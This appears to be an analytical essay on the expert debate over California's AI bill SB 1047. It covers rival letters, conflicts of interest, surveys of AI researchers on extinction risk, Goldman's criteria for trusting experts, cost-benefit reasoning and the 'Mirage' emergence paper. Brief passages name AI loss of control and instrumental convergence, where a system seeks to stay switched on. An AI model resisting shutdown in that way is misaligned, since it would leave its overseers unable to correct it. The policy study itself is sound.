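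Supporters answered Li mainly by disputing her account of the bill. Bengio replied to her, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for doubting the abilities of current AI. In an open letter that began "Dear Fei-Fei", Marcus wrote that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of grave harms, not to predict every use of a model. He added that companies able to spend $100 million on training were "not exactly 'little-tech'", and that Li had proposed nothing concrete to deal with mass casualties or large cyberattacks. He also quoted the professors' line about sandwich shops and hairdressers, which he thought she had failed to address.

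That was a better reply than Gandhi's appeal to citation counts. Citations measure how much other researchers have used someone's work, and a legislator cannot settle a disagreement about the future by comparing them. She also cannot learn what most researchers think from two lists that campaigners assembled. Surveys of the field are a better guide to that.

### Expertise in machine learning is not expertise in law or economics

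The case for SB 1047 included claims about how courts would interpret it, how companies would respond and whether the federal government would act. Winning a Turing Award does not give someone special insight into any of these. Opponents tended to make this objection by offering a different kind of expertise, and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo did so most fully.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August that even the amended bill would harm the national interest. They based this conclusion "in no small part" on advice from the House Science Committee's Democratic staff, whom they described as mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. They also noted that they had helped to write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and that the committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus.

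Some of their reasons can be judged without any knowledge of neural networks. They argued that if California restricted open models, developers could release them in another state and Californians would still download them. They thought controls on the physical tools needed to make a biological or chemical weapon would be more useful. They also argued that if only a few large firms had to comply with the bill, those firms might gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect their position, a claim that a specialist in regulation is better equipped to judge than Hinton.

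Lawyers disagreed with one another too. Unlike Lessig, Mark Lemley, the most cited American scholar of intellectual property law, had doubts about the bill. He said in an interview with Stanford Law School that startups would struggle to comply and that he was not sure the benefits were worth the costs. He also strayed outside his field, into computer science, when he said that people who feared rogue AI were confusing a model's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He wrongly described the bill as requiring companies to evaluate "all AI projects", when it applied only to covered models.

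Supporters answered the objection by recruiting experts in law and economics. Lessig addressed the legal questions. On the economics, Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies, especially Silicon Valley's. She said that its technology industry "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Saxenian had relevant expertise, but she assumed that the regulation was reasonable and its burden small, and opponents disputed both.

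Lessig also quoted Lofgren and Eshoo's doubts about the evidence of danger and asked, "When did members of Congress become experts in AI?" They could have pointed to their staff's expertise. Lessig is no more an expert on AI than they are, so his question is useful only for directing readers back to the computer scientists.

The objection also weakens the authority of the scientists who opposed the bill. Li's main claims were about liability and about how programmers, investors and universities would react, and her research on image recognition gave her no special knowledge of either. She did know from direct experience how universities use open models, so her opinion was useful on that narrower subject. Bengio's and Hinton's opinions were likewise most useful on what future models might be able to do.

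### Ideology and money

Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, made a version of this charge when he responded to a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism. He wrote "EA just doing EA things", Goldman reported. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, and some of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, funded the Center for AI Safety. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded some of the other groups on the list.

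The charge does not require anyone to have been dishonest. In this account, a few wealthy donors come to believe that AI may destroy humanity, and they fund organisations that share this belief. The organisations publish reports, seek scientists' support and sponsor a bill. A legislator then hears many warnings that sound independent, although much of the money behind them came from the same few people.

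Other opponents alleged that supporters expected to profit. After the veto, Ng (2024) wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that talk of speculative risks leaves room for lobbying that can "enrich a small number of people" at everyone else's expense. Jan Alberts, a signer of the *Open Letter*, told Newsom that the bill's supporters had set up companies to benefit from it. Neither named a person or a company.

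Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, was accused of having a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, he responded by giving away about $20 million in equity. He was also an adviser to xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047. Most of the blog's account came from anonymous supporters of the bill. The blog also disputed that the campaign belonged to one movement, describing the group behind Economic Security California Action as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster and had allied with the campaign's other groups.

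Supporters made similar allegations in return. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that academics with funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had misdescribed the bill's shutdown requirement. The firm was among the bill's fiercest critics and had set up a website urging people to write to the legislature opposing it.

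The firm had also invested in Li's new company, World Labs, which TIME described as a $1 billion startup when it reported her opposition. World Labs had raised $230 million, according to a Fortune (2024) report on the veto. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, the socialist magazine Jacobin complained that neither Li's article in Fortune nor the politicians who cited it had mentioned the investment. The author note beside Li's article describes her only as a computer scientist widely known as the "Godmother of AI".

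Neither side consistently disclosed relevant connections. LeCun signed the *Open Letter* as a professor at New York University, without mentioning his job at Meta, which opposed the bill. Lessig's article praises the bill's protection of whistleblowers, but the author's note under it leaves out his work for OpenAI employees. The work was unpaid, but a reader might still have wanted to know about it. Bengio's article did disclose the part Wiener's office played in it.

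A financial interest of this kind is a good reason to check what someone says, but it does not show that the person is wrong. Li wrote that the shutdown duty would affect programs that other people had downloaded. Anyone can check that claim against the text of the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company does not affect the result. The money may not have influenced her opinion, because investors and foundations often support people who already agree with them. The same applies to Open Philanthropy and the Center for AI Safety.

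A speaker's interests matter more when readers cannot check the claim. Readers had to take largely on trust both Li's forecast that developers would "pull back and act defensively" and the four professors' statement that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify precautions. When a speaker has a stake in the matter, or is close to a movement with strong convictions about it, readers should give such judgments somewhat less weight and look harder for independent support. The allegations about sponsors and donors therefore did little to weaken Lessig's reading of the statute, which others could check. They were more relevant to the letter's claims about danger, although Tan, Ng and Alberts offered no evidence that money had shaped what Hinton, Bengio or Russell believed.

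### Evidence before opinion

The objection that applied most directly to the four-author letter was that laws should rest on evidence, not on an expert's confidence. Lofgren made it the day the letter was published, in her own letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats released. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and argued that the bill would hold developers liable based on standard tests that did not yet exist, ones that would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm.

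Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They added that AI safety researchers did not agree on the field's scope or definitions. As a warning, they cited a report's finding that language models suddenly develop new abilities as they grow, which in their view a later statistical analysis had debunked. CalChamber quoted university researchers who called AI risk forecasting and the assessment of models' capabilities "unscientific".

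This objection is more serious than pointing to famous scientists on the other side, because it would hold even if every Turing Award winner had signed the letter. It applies to the precautions as well as the danger. If nobody can reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, a law that makes companies measure it may produce paperwork but do little to improve safety.

Some opponents who demanded evidence were less strict about their own. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, joined seven other groups in telling Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They quoted academic research finding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. But SB 1047 also covered attacks by people using a model as a tool, and a model does not have to learn independently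 to give a terrorist useful instructions. The groups also mentioned academics at leading universities who opposed the bill, so they too were relying on opinion.

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He cited press reports of tests in which national security experts found AI models coming close to dangerous ability with biological weapons, documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic identified such weapons as a possible threat from their models, and advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards body. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

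Much of this was also expert opinion, but of a different kind from the professors' letter. Esvelt's expertise was in biology, and another expert Wiener quoted had tested a model intensively and reported that it had gone from very poor to "quite good" within a year. Other people can repeat and dispute test results, which they can't do with a general assurance that the risks are significant.

Wiener answered the complaint that standards were missing by saying that a legislature that waits until standards are completely clear will never pass a law. SB 1047 directed developers to consider industry practice and NIST's guidance as these developed, so its requirements could improve along with the science. He conceded that NIST had published only a detailed draft of its guidance on the most relevant risks. Gandhi was less careful and told the members of Congress simply that NIST had released the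 guidance in July.

Gandhi also argued that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and pointed out that leading companies had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. Lessig thought it absurd to ask for past casualties as proof, since the bill's purpose was to prevent the first ones. He wrote that bioengineering had not caused mass casualties either, and that nobody took that as a reason to leave it unregulated.

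Lessig's point answers the demand for an actual catastrophe, but not Lofgren's more careful objection. She asked whether anyone could measure the danger well enough to make developers legally responsible for it. The companies' promises show that they were willing to run tests, not that the tests worked. The best reply came from the 15 August amendments, because under their reasonable care standard, immature tests would have limited what the law required of a developer. Lofgren wrote her first letter before those amendments, when the bill's wording was stricter.

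Newsom later adopted the objection about evidence, complaining that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Ng quoted this complaint with approval. Wiener had answered Lofgren in August with a list of sources, but this time he returned to citing expert reputation, saying in the sponsors' press release that the bill was the work of "some of the leading AI minds on the planet".

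## Whether the signers spoke for AI researchers

The four professors did not claim to represent their field. In the letter they called themselves "some of the experts", and Bengio later wrote only that "many experts" shared his view of the bill. Yann LeCun had made a bolder claim in the spring of 2023, calling it a "simple fact" that people "terrified of AGI are rarely the people who actually build AI models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual work.) That June he dismissed the idea of an existential threat from AI as "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

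If LeCun was right about the people who build AI, a legislator in 2024 could have treated Hinton and Bengio as famous exceptions. Lists of names can't show whether he was right, but surveys can, within limits.

### What signatures can show

The SB 1047 letters list only the people who agreed to sign. Nobody knows how many others the organisers asked, how many refused or how many never heard of the letters, so nobody can work out what share of AI researchers agreed.

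Roughly 20,000 people publish at the leading AI venues in a year, so either side could have found 200 names even if only 1% of them agreed with it. The sponsors' "over 70 academic researchers" and the nine professors on the rival letter asking for a veto would therefore fit with anywhere from 1% to 99% of researchers supporting SB 1047. The gap between 70 and nine may only mean that one side tried harder to recruit professors.

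Self-selection can greatly distort results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 50.5%, with a median between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some of the gap arose because the audience were not mainly AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. But people who choose to attend an event about extinction are a poor guide to the views of people who don't.

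The employees' signatures show that some people who build advanced models were worried. But LeCun had said this was "rarely" the case, and a few dozen signatures can't show whether he was right.

### The survey legislators could have read

A much better source, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), appeared in January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced the bill. It surveyed people who had published in 2022 at any of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey reached 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15%).

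Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random:

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

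The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

Asked more broadly about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 58% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

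These figures are strong evidence against the idea that most AI researchers considered the danger negligible. They are weaker evidence against what LeCun actually said, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and expects things to go well is hardly "terrified". Another result supports him, as about 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently took the risk seriously but also thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons.

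Neither Hinton's nor LeCun's view of the size of the risk was typical. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as about 50% for Hinton and 0% for LeCun, taken from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The survey's usual median of 5% is much closer to LeCun's estimate. But the difference between 0% and 5% may matter more for a decision about precautions than the difference between 5% and 50%.

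Extinction is also far worse than the least severe of the bill's critical harms. The survey question closest to those harms was about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, over the next thirty years. Of the 1,345 people who rated this and other scenarios, 73% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. That is the best support for the four-author letter in the survey, but respondents could have been concerned because they thought the scenario was likely or because it would be terrible. The letter's "within years" was also a much shorter horizon.

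#### How far to trust it

Most of the people contacted did not reply, and their answers could in principle have changed the result greatly. Among those who did reply, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Across everyone contacted, that share would be about 9% if all the nonrespondents had put the chance below 5%, and 94% if they had all put it at 5% or more.

Grace and colleagues took steps to make such extremes unlikely. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In *FAQ*, a later defence of the method, Katja Grace adds that about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI did not produce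 that figure.

The team also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore represents senior and industry scientists, such as LeCun, least well, though the median answer was 5% among both industry and academic respondents.

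A sceptical legislator might have noticed that Open Philanthropy, which supported the Center for AI Safety, also funded the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objections to effective altruism's focus on speculative threats and faulted how the survey framed its extinction questions. Grace replies that funding for such work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please a donor, and that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias. Her team had also registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so critics could check the calculations.

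The criticism of the framing is harder to dismiss. Extinction from losing control of AI should be less likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause it. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave the higher median estimate. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked the question. The 5% is best read as "small but not negligible", and is too imprecise to use in calculating how much regulation is worth its cost.

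### Surveys since the veto

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about a tenth answered. Of his 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics and about ten were AI safety researchers.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Quoting only one of these figures would be accurate but could give a misleading picture of the field.

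Field found one cluster of respondents who thought of AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, and another who expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Those in the first cluster tended to know less of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

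The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. And the safety researchers were less familiar than others with parts of ordinary machine learning, which a sceptic could just as fairly cite against them.

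Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four readings, including an essay by Stuart Russell, one of the signers, on why a machine that does exactly what people ask may still do harm. Russell's essay got the highest ratings for how convincing it was, but opinions barely changed after any of the readings. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

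A larger survey seemed to point the other way. A team at University College London asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk, which did not make the top ten. Grace says the survey's sample was 53% larger than hers, at about 4,250 people, but its response rate was only 4%. She has an interest in defending her own survey, but response rates are a fair point of comparison.

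The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks that extinction has a 5% chance and that AI-generated misinformation is certain to get worse might name misinformation as the greater worry. False information also drew the most concern in the 2023 survey, with 86% calling the concern substantial or extreme. The London result is better evidence on priorities. It gives some support to the complaint that SB 1047 passed over present harms, but it is weak evidence on whether researchers thought catastrophe was possible.

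According to Tech Brew (2025), the London team concluded that researchers' varied opinions were being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". This fairly describes the SB 1047 debate, in which both campaigns led with their most famous scientists.

Newer work has not settled the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, but 99% of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and few worked for the leading AI companies. It is therefore useful for ranking dangers but not for estimating how many AI researchers are worried. Grace ran her survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when she defended the method in writing in October 2025.

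### Thinking AI dangerous is not the same as backing SB 1047

The surveys are fairly good evidence that most researchers think severe harm is possible, but much weaker evidence about whether researchers want regulation. A researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and oppose SB 1047 as useless, or put it at zero and support the bill because of cyberattacks.

In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. However, paying for research is much easier to support than fining companies. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 38% chose faster, so the field does not appear united behind restraint.

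*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about legislation, but only for AI systems that might have subjective experiences. Asked whether governments should regulate such systems now, about 250 AI researchers averaged −0.09 on a scale where zero is neutral, compared with 0.81 for members of the public. The researchers firmly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them (−1.17), and they wanted developers to adopt safeguards now (0.79). If they felt the same about dangerous models, they would have liked SB 1047's precautions more than making them law, but this is a guess because machine experience is a very different subject from bioweapons.

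None of these surveys asked about SB 1047. The 2023 survey closed before the bill existed, and its answers about extinction don't show whether a majority would have supported or opposed the bill. Even a majority would have settled less than either campaign wanted, because whether to accept slower innovation in return for less risk is partly a question of values and policy. Sandman (2017), in a column on risk communication, argues that technical experts deserve no special credibility on such questions.

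### Alvin Goldman's tests

A legislator still had to decide how much to trust Hinton and Bengio when LeCun and Li disagreed with them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use in such cases: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought this evidence would sometimes justify trusting one expert over another but would often leave a layperson unable to decide.

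Goldman separates statements in an argument that only specialists can assess from those that anyone can check. Anyone could check how far the shutdown duty reached, and Bengio described it more accurately than Li did. Only specialists could assess whether future models would help someone build a weapon. For such questions, Goldman suggests watching whether one side keeps answering the other's points without getting an answer back, but he warns that a quick, polished reply may show only skill in debate. This test gives no clear winner, because Li hardly discussed catastrophe and Bengio left some of her complaints unanswered. In VentureBeat's summary, published after Hinton endorsed the employees' statement, LeCun held that such fears were premature and could harm open research. A legislator could not judge whether they were premature without knowing the field.

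Goldman uses probability theory to show that agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, so the odds are 1 to 4. A scientist then warns of it. If he would give that warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not, the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A second scientist then gives the same warning. If he repeats whatever the first one says, the probability stays at 33%. If he is equally reliable and reached his view separately, the odds double again and the probability rises to 50%.

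Hinton and Bengio probably fall somewhere in between. They had worked on the same techniques for decades and signed the same text, but their shared background did not determine their opinion, since LeCun had much the same background and reached the opposite conclusion. The wider survey evidence supports them over LeCun on whether the danger deserves attention, but it doesn't support a figure as high as Hinton's. It can't be used to judge Li's case, which was mostly about the bill's effects on research and open models.

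**Credentials.** These produce a tie. The same Turing Award went to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and Li's standing in image recognition is beyond dispute.

The two sides differed in their financial interests. LeCun's employer and an investor in Li's company both opposed the bill, whereas Hinton had left Google to speak freely. In a medical study Goldman cites, 38% of reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when nonprofit organisations sponsored the work, but only 5% did when drug companies sponsored it. On financial interests alone, a legislator had some reason to prefer Hinton and Bengio. But Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and AI safety research attracts more money when AI looks dangerous. Outsiders find that kind of bias much harder to detect.

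Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. He gives the example of an eclipse. Only an astronomer can predict today that one will occur on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. In August 2024, nobody could check the two sides' forecasts of catastrophe this way. AI researchers in general had a poor record on timing. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their aggregate forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

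Forecasts of what AI can do are quicker to check. Epoch AI examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom thought advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Their median predictions of 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This lends some credibility to worried people's sense of how fast AI is progressing, but the forecasters were mainly junior professionals, and test scores are much easier to predict than disasters.

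A few years without a catastrophe would not vindicate LeCun either. If one scientist gives a catastrophe a 5% chance over a decade and another gives it no chance, both expect the decade to pass safely. If it does, the odds that the second scientist is right rise by a factor of only about 1.05.

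## Whether catastrophic risk was near enough to justify the bill

Two claims in the four-author letter had timeframes. The signers wrote that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and that striking out the bill's basic measures would look like a worse mistake "within a year". By December 2026, enough time had passed to compare both claims with events. The signers also wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, but they gave no timeframe for this claim, and its meaning depends on how one reads "probable".

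### Two meanings of "probable"

In ordinary English, "probable" means more likely than not. If the signers meant that, they were telling Newsom that an AI catastrophe had a better than even chance of happening. Nothing in the letter supports so strong a claim, and later in the same paragraph Bengio and colleagues wrote only of "a real possibility".

"Probable" can also mean too likely to ignore. American police need "probable cause" to search a house, and a judge can decide they have it without believing that the search is more likely than not to find evidence. The signers' wording fits this meaning better, because they wrote that the risks were probable *enough* to make precautions necessary. The surveys of AI researchers support the claim in this sense.

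How likely a harm must be to justify a precaution depends on how bad the harm would be, how burdensome the precaution is and how much it helps. A 1% chance of failure is enough reason to check a parachute, though the same chance of rain wouldn't be enough to carry an umbrella. The signers gave no figure for any of these three factors.

### When a precaution pays for itself

In money terms, a precaution is worth taking when

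Δp × H > C

Here Δp is the cut in the probability of the disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of the precaution. Dividing C by H gives the smallest cut that makes the precaution worthwhile.

In a hypothetical case, testing and safeguards for one model cost $50 million, a deliberately high figure for a bill that covered models costing as little as $100 million to train. If the disaster would do $500 million of damage, the precautions must cut its probability by 10 percentage points to break even, say from 12% to 2%. If the probability was below 10% to begin with, no precaution at that price could pay for itself. If the disaster would do $50 billion of damage, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is enough, say from 0.3% to 0.2%.

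Expensive precautions make sense against the largest disasters the bill covered even if the chance of one is what most people would call tiny, but against the smallest only if the chance is alarmingly high. So two people who agree on the chance of a disaster can disagree about the bill because they are imagining disasters of different sizes.

The formula also shows why a company might decline a precaution that is good for everyone else. If the company expects to pay for only $1 billion of a $50 billion disaster, the precaution must cut the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points to be worth the same $50 million to the company. Deaths widen the gap, because most of the harm they cause other people will not appear in the company's accounts.

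In the formula, a precaution's benefit depends on how far it reduces the danger, and that reduction can be small even when the danger is great. Suppose there is a 2% chance of the $50 billion disaster. If the bill's measures would prevent a quarter of such disasters, they cut the chance by half a percentage point, which is worth $250 million. If they would prevent only one in a hundred, the benefit is $10 million, which is less than the precautions cost.

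Lofgren and Eshoo expected SB 1047 to have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, because models released elsewhere would still reach California. Someone who fully agreed with the professors about the danger could accept that argument and oppose the bill.

### The "science fiction" argument

The signers replied to the "science fiction" charge that if the risks were imaginary, companies had nothing to lose from accountability. This resembles the case for wearing a seat belt, which is almost no trouble if there is no crash and may save your life if there is one. This kind of argument doesn't require an estimate of probability, but it works only if the precaution imposes almost no burden when the danger is absent.

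SB 1047's duties would have imposed costs even on developers of harmless models. NetChoice and its allies complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", and they were right that its duties would have applied to developers before anyone had done anything wrong.

Legal uncertainty is a cost too. Suppose hackers cause a $600 million blackout after using a chatbot for routine help with their code. The developer thinks the help was trivial, but the Attorney General thinks the model "materially enabled" the attack. No court had interpreted that phrase in the bill, so the developer could spend years and a lot of money on the case even if it won. Even a company that thinks AI catastrophes are fiction may worry that a judge or jury will disagree.

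Opponents sometimes overstated this burden. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told Newsom on 6 September that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". The complaint about guarantees was partly fair to the July text, which set a standard of reasonable assurance. But the legislature had since replaced that standard with reasonable care, under which a court would mainly examine the developer's culpability.

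The signers' argument is stronger if it is limited to liability for actual disasters, and the 15 August amendments to the penalties brought the bill closer to that limit. A company that still objected to liability either thought a disaster was possible or did not trust the courts to assign blame correctly.

Wiener answered the same charge differently. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he said the bill focused on new pathogens and on cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, rather than on "Terminator" scenarios. He called the harms it targeted catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". This was a better answer than the professors', because pathogens and cyberattacks already exist and can't be dismissed as fiction, but it leaves open how much AI models add to the danger.

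### The House Democrats' scientific objections

Democrats in Congress made the most careful sceptical case, in three letters written within two weeks. In the first, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but that discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. She also cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government not to restrict open models for now and to watch for emerging risks.

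On 15 August, eight members of Congress told Newsom that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to the Assembly speaker that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". They added that Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of claims about AI, had contradicted many of the bill's assumptions in testimony to their committee in October 2023.

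The strongest version of the objection is that without reliable tests, a legislature cannot tell a 5% risk from a 0.005% one, or estimate how much its precautions would reduce either, while the costs of those precautions are fairly certain.

However, immature testing is a poor reason for reassurance, because a test that cannot confirm that a model is dangerous usually cannot confirm that it is safe either. The lack of evidence in 2024 may have meant only that few people had looked properly. The advice to monitor open models also works only if somebody is testing them, and testing was a large part of what SB 1047 required.

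#### What the "Mirage" paper found

Lofgren and Eshoo gave their main scientific example in a footnote, where they wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. An emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Such abilities matter for safety because a dangerous one could appear in the next model without warning.

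The analysis they cited was a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The three Stanford researchers argued that many of these sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model is working out a sum with a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − *p*).

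| Chance of getting each digit right | Answers with all five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, and the number of wrong digits falls steadily. But a researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers sees the model go from rarely adding correctly to usually doing so.

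Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, using multiplication and addition problems. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers. They also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% of them came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They could produce apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

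This is good evidence against some reports of sudden abilities, but it does not justify the word "debunked". Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot display emergent abilities. They also did not examine the "sparks" report, a separate Microsoft paper about GPT-4.

They were also studying how suddenly abilities appear, not how dangerous those abilities become. A model that improves smoothly can still become able to help someone build a weapon. If anything, smooth improvement would make a law like SB 1047 more workable, because developers could see signs of a dangerous ability in smaller models and prepare for it.

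All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right way to measure some dangers, because a weapon may not work if one step in the instructions is wrong. In the table, a model that gets 70% of the steps right usually fails, and one that gets 90% right usually succeeds. The danger to people can therefore rise suddenly even if the model's underlying skill grew gradually.

Evidence against the paper's explanation was available before the House Democrats wrote their letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), published that March, tested both all-or-nothing and gradual scoring on two exam-style tests. With either method, scores began to rise only after the model's training error fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

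#### The supporters' reply

Supporters answered that lawmakers did not have to wait for a finished science of testing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice went further and wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". Gandhi's two main examples were that AI systems had already provided practical help with acquiring biological weapons and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills. These examples show what a model could do, but they are not critical harms, since nobody had died or lost $500 million.

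Wiener answered the complaint that the bill ignored present harms by listing nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. This was a good enough answer to that complaint, but it doesn't show whether the risks SB 1047 addressed were real.

Bengio later described the problem more evenly than the letter had. The International AI Safety Report, which he led, calls it an "evidence dilemma" in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, which is close to what Lofgren had been saying. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if AI abilities improve suddenly.

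Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Much more of that data became available over the next two years.

### The first year

The signers' one-year forecast ran until August 2025. The best check on it is an expert report that Newsom commissioned, published in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's most prominent critics, was one of the report's three leaders, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of the bill's supporters.

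Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that AI models had improved rapidly since the veto. They found growing evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and growing evidence for concern about loss of control. The evidence had grown even in the three months since their own draft. Much of it came from the developers:

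| Developer | Date | What it reported about its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2025 | Medium risk for weapons of mass destruction, for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | A "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats |
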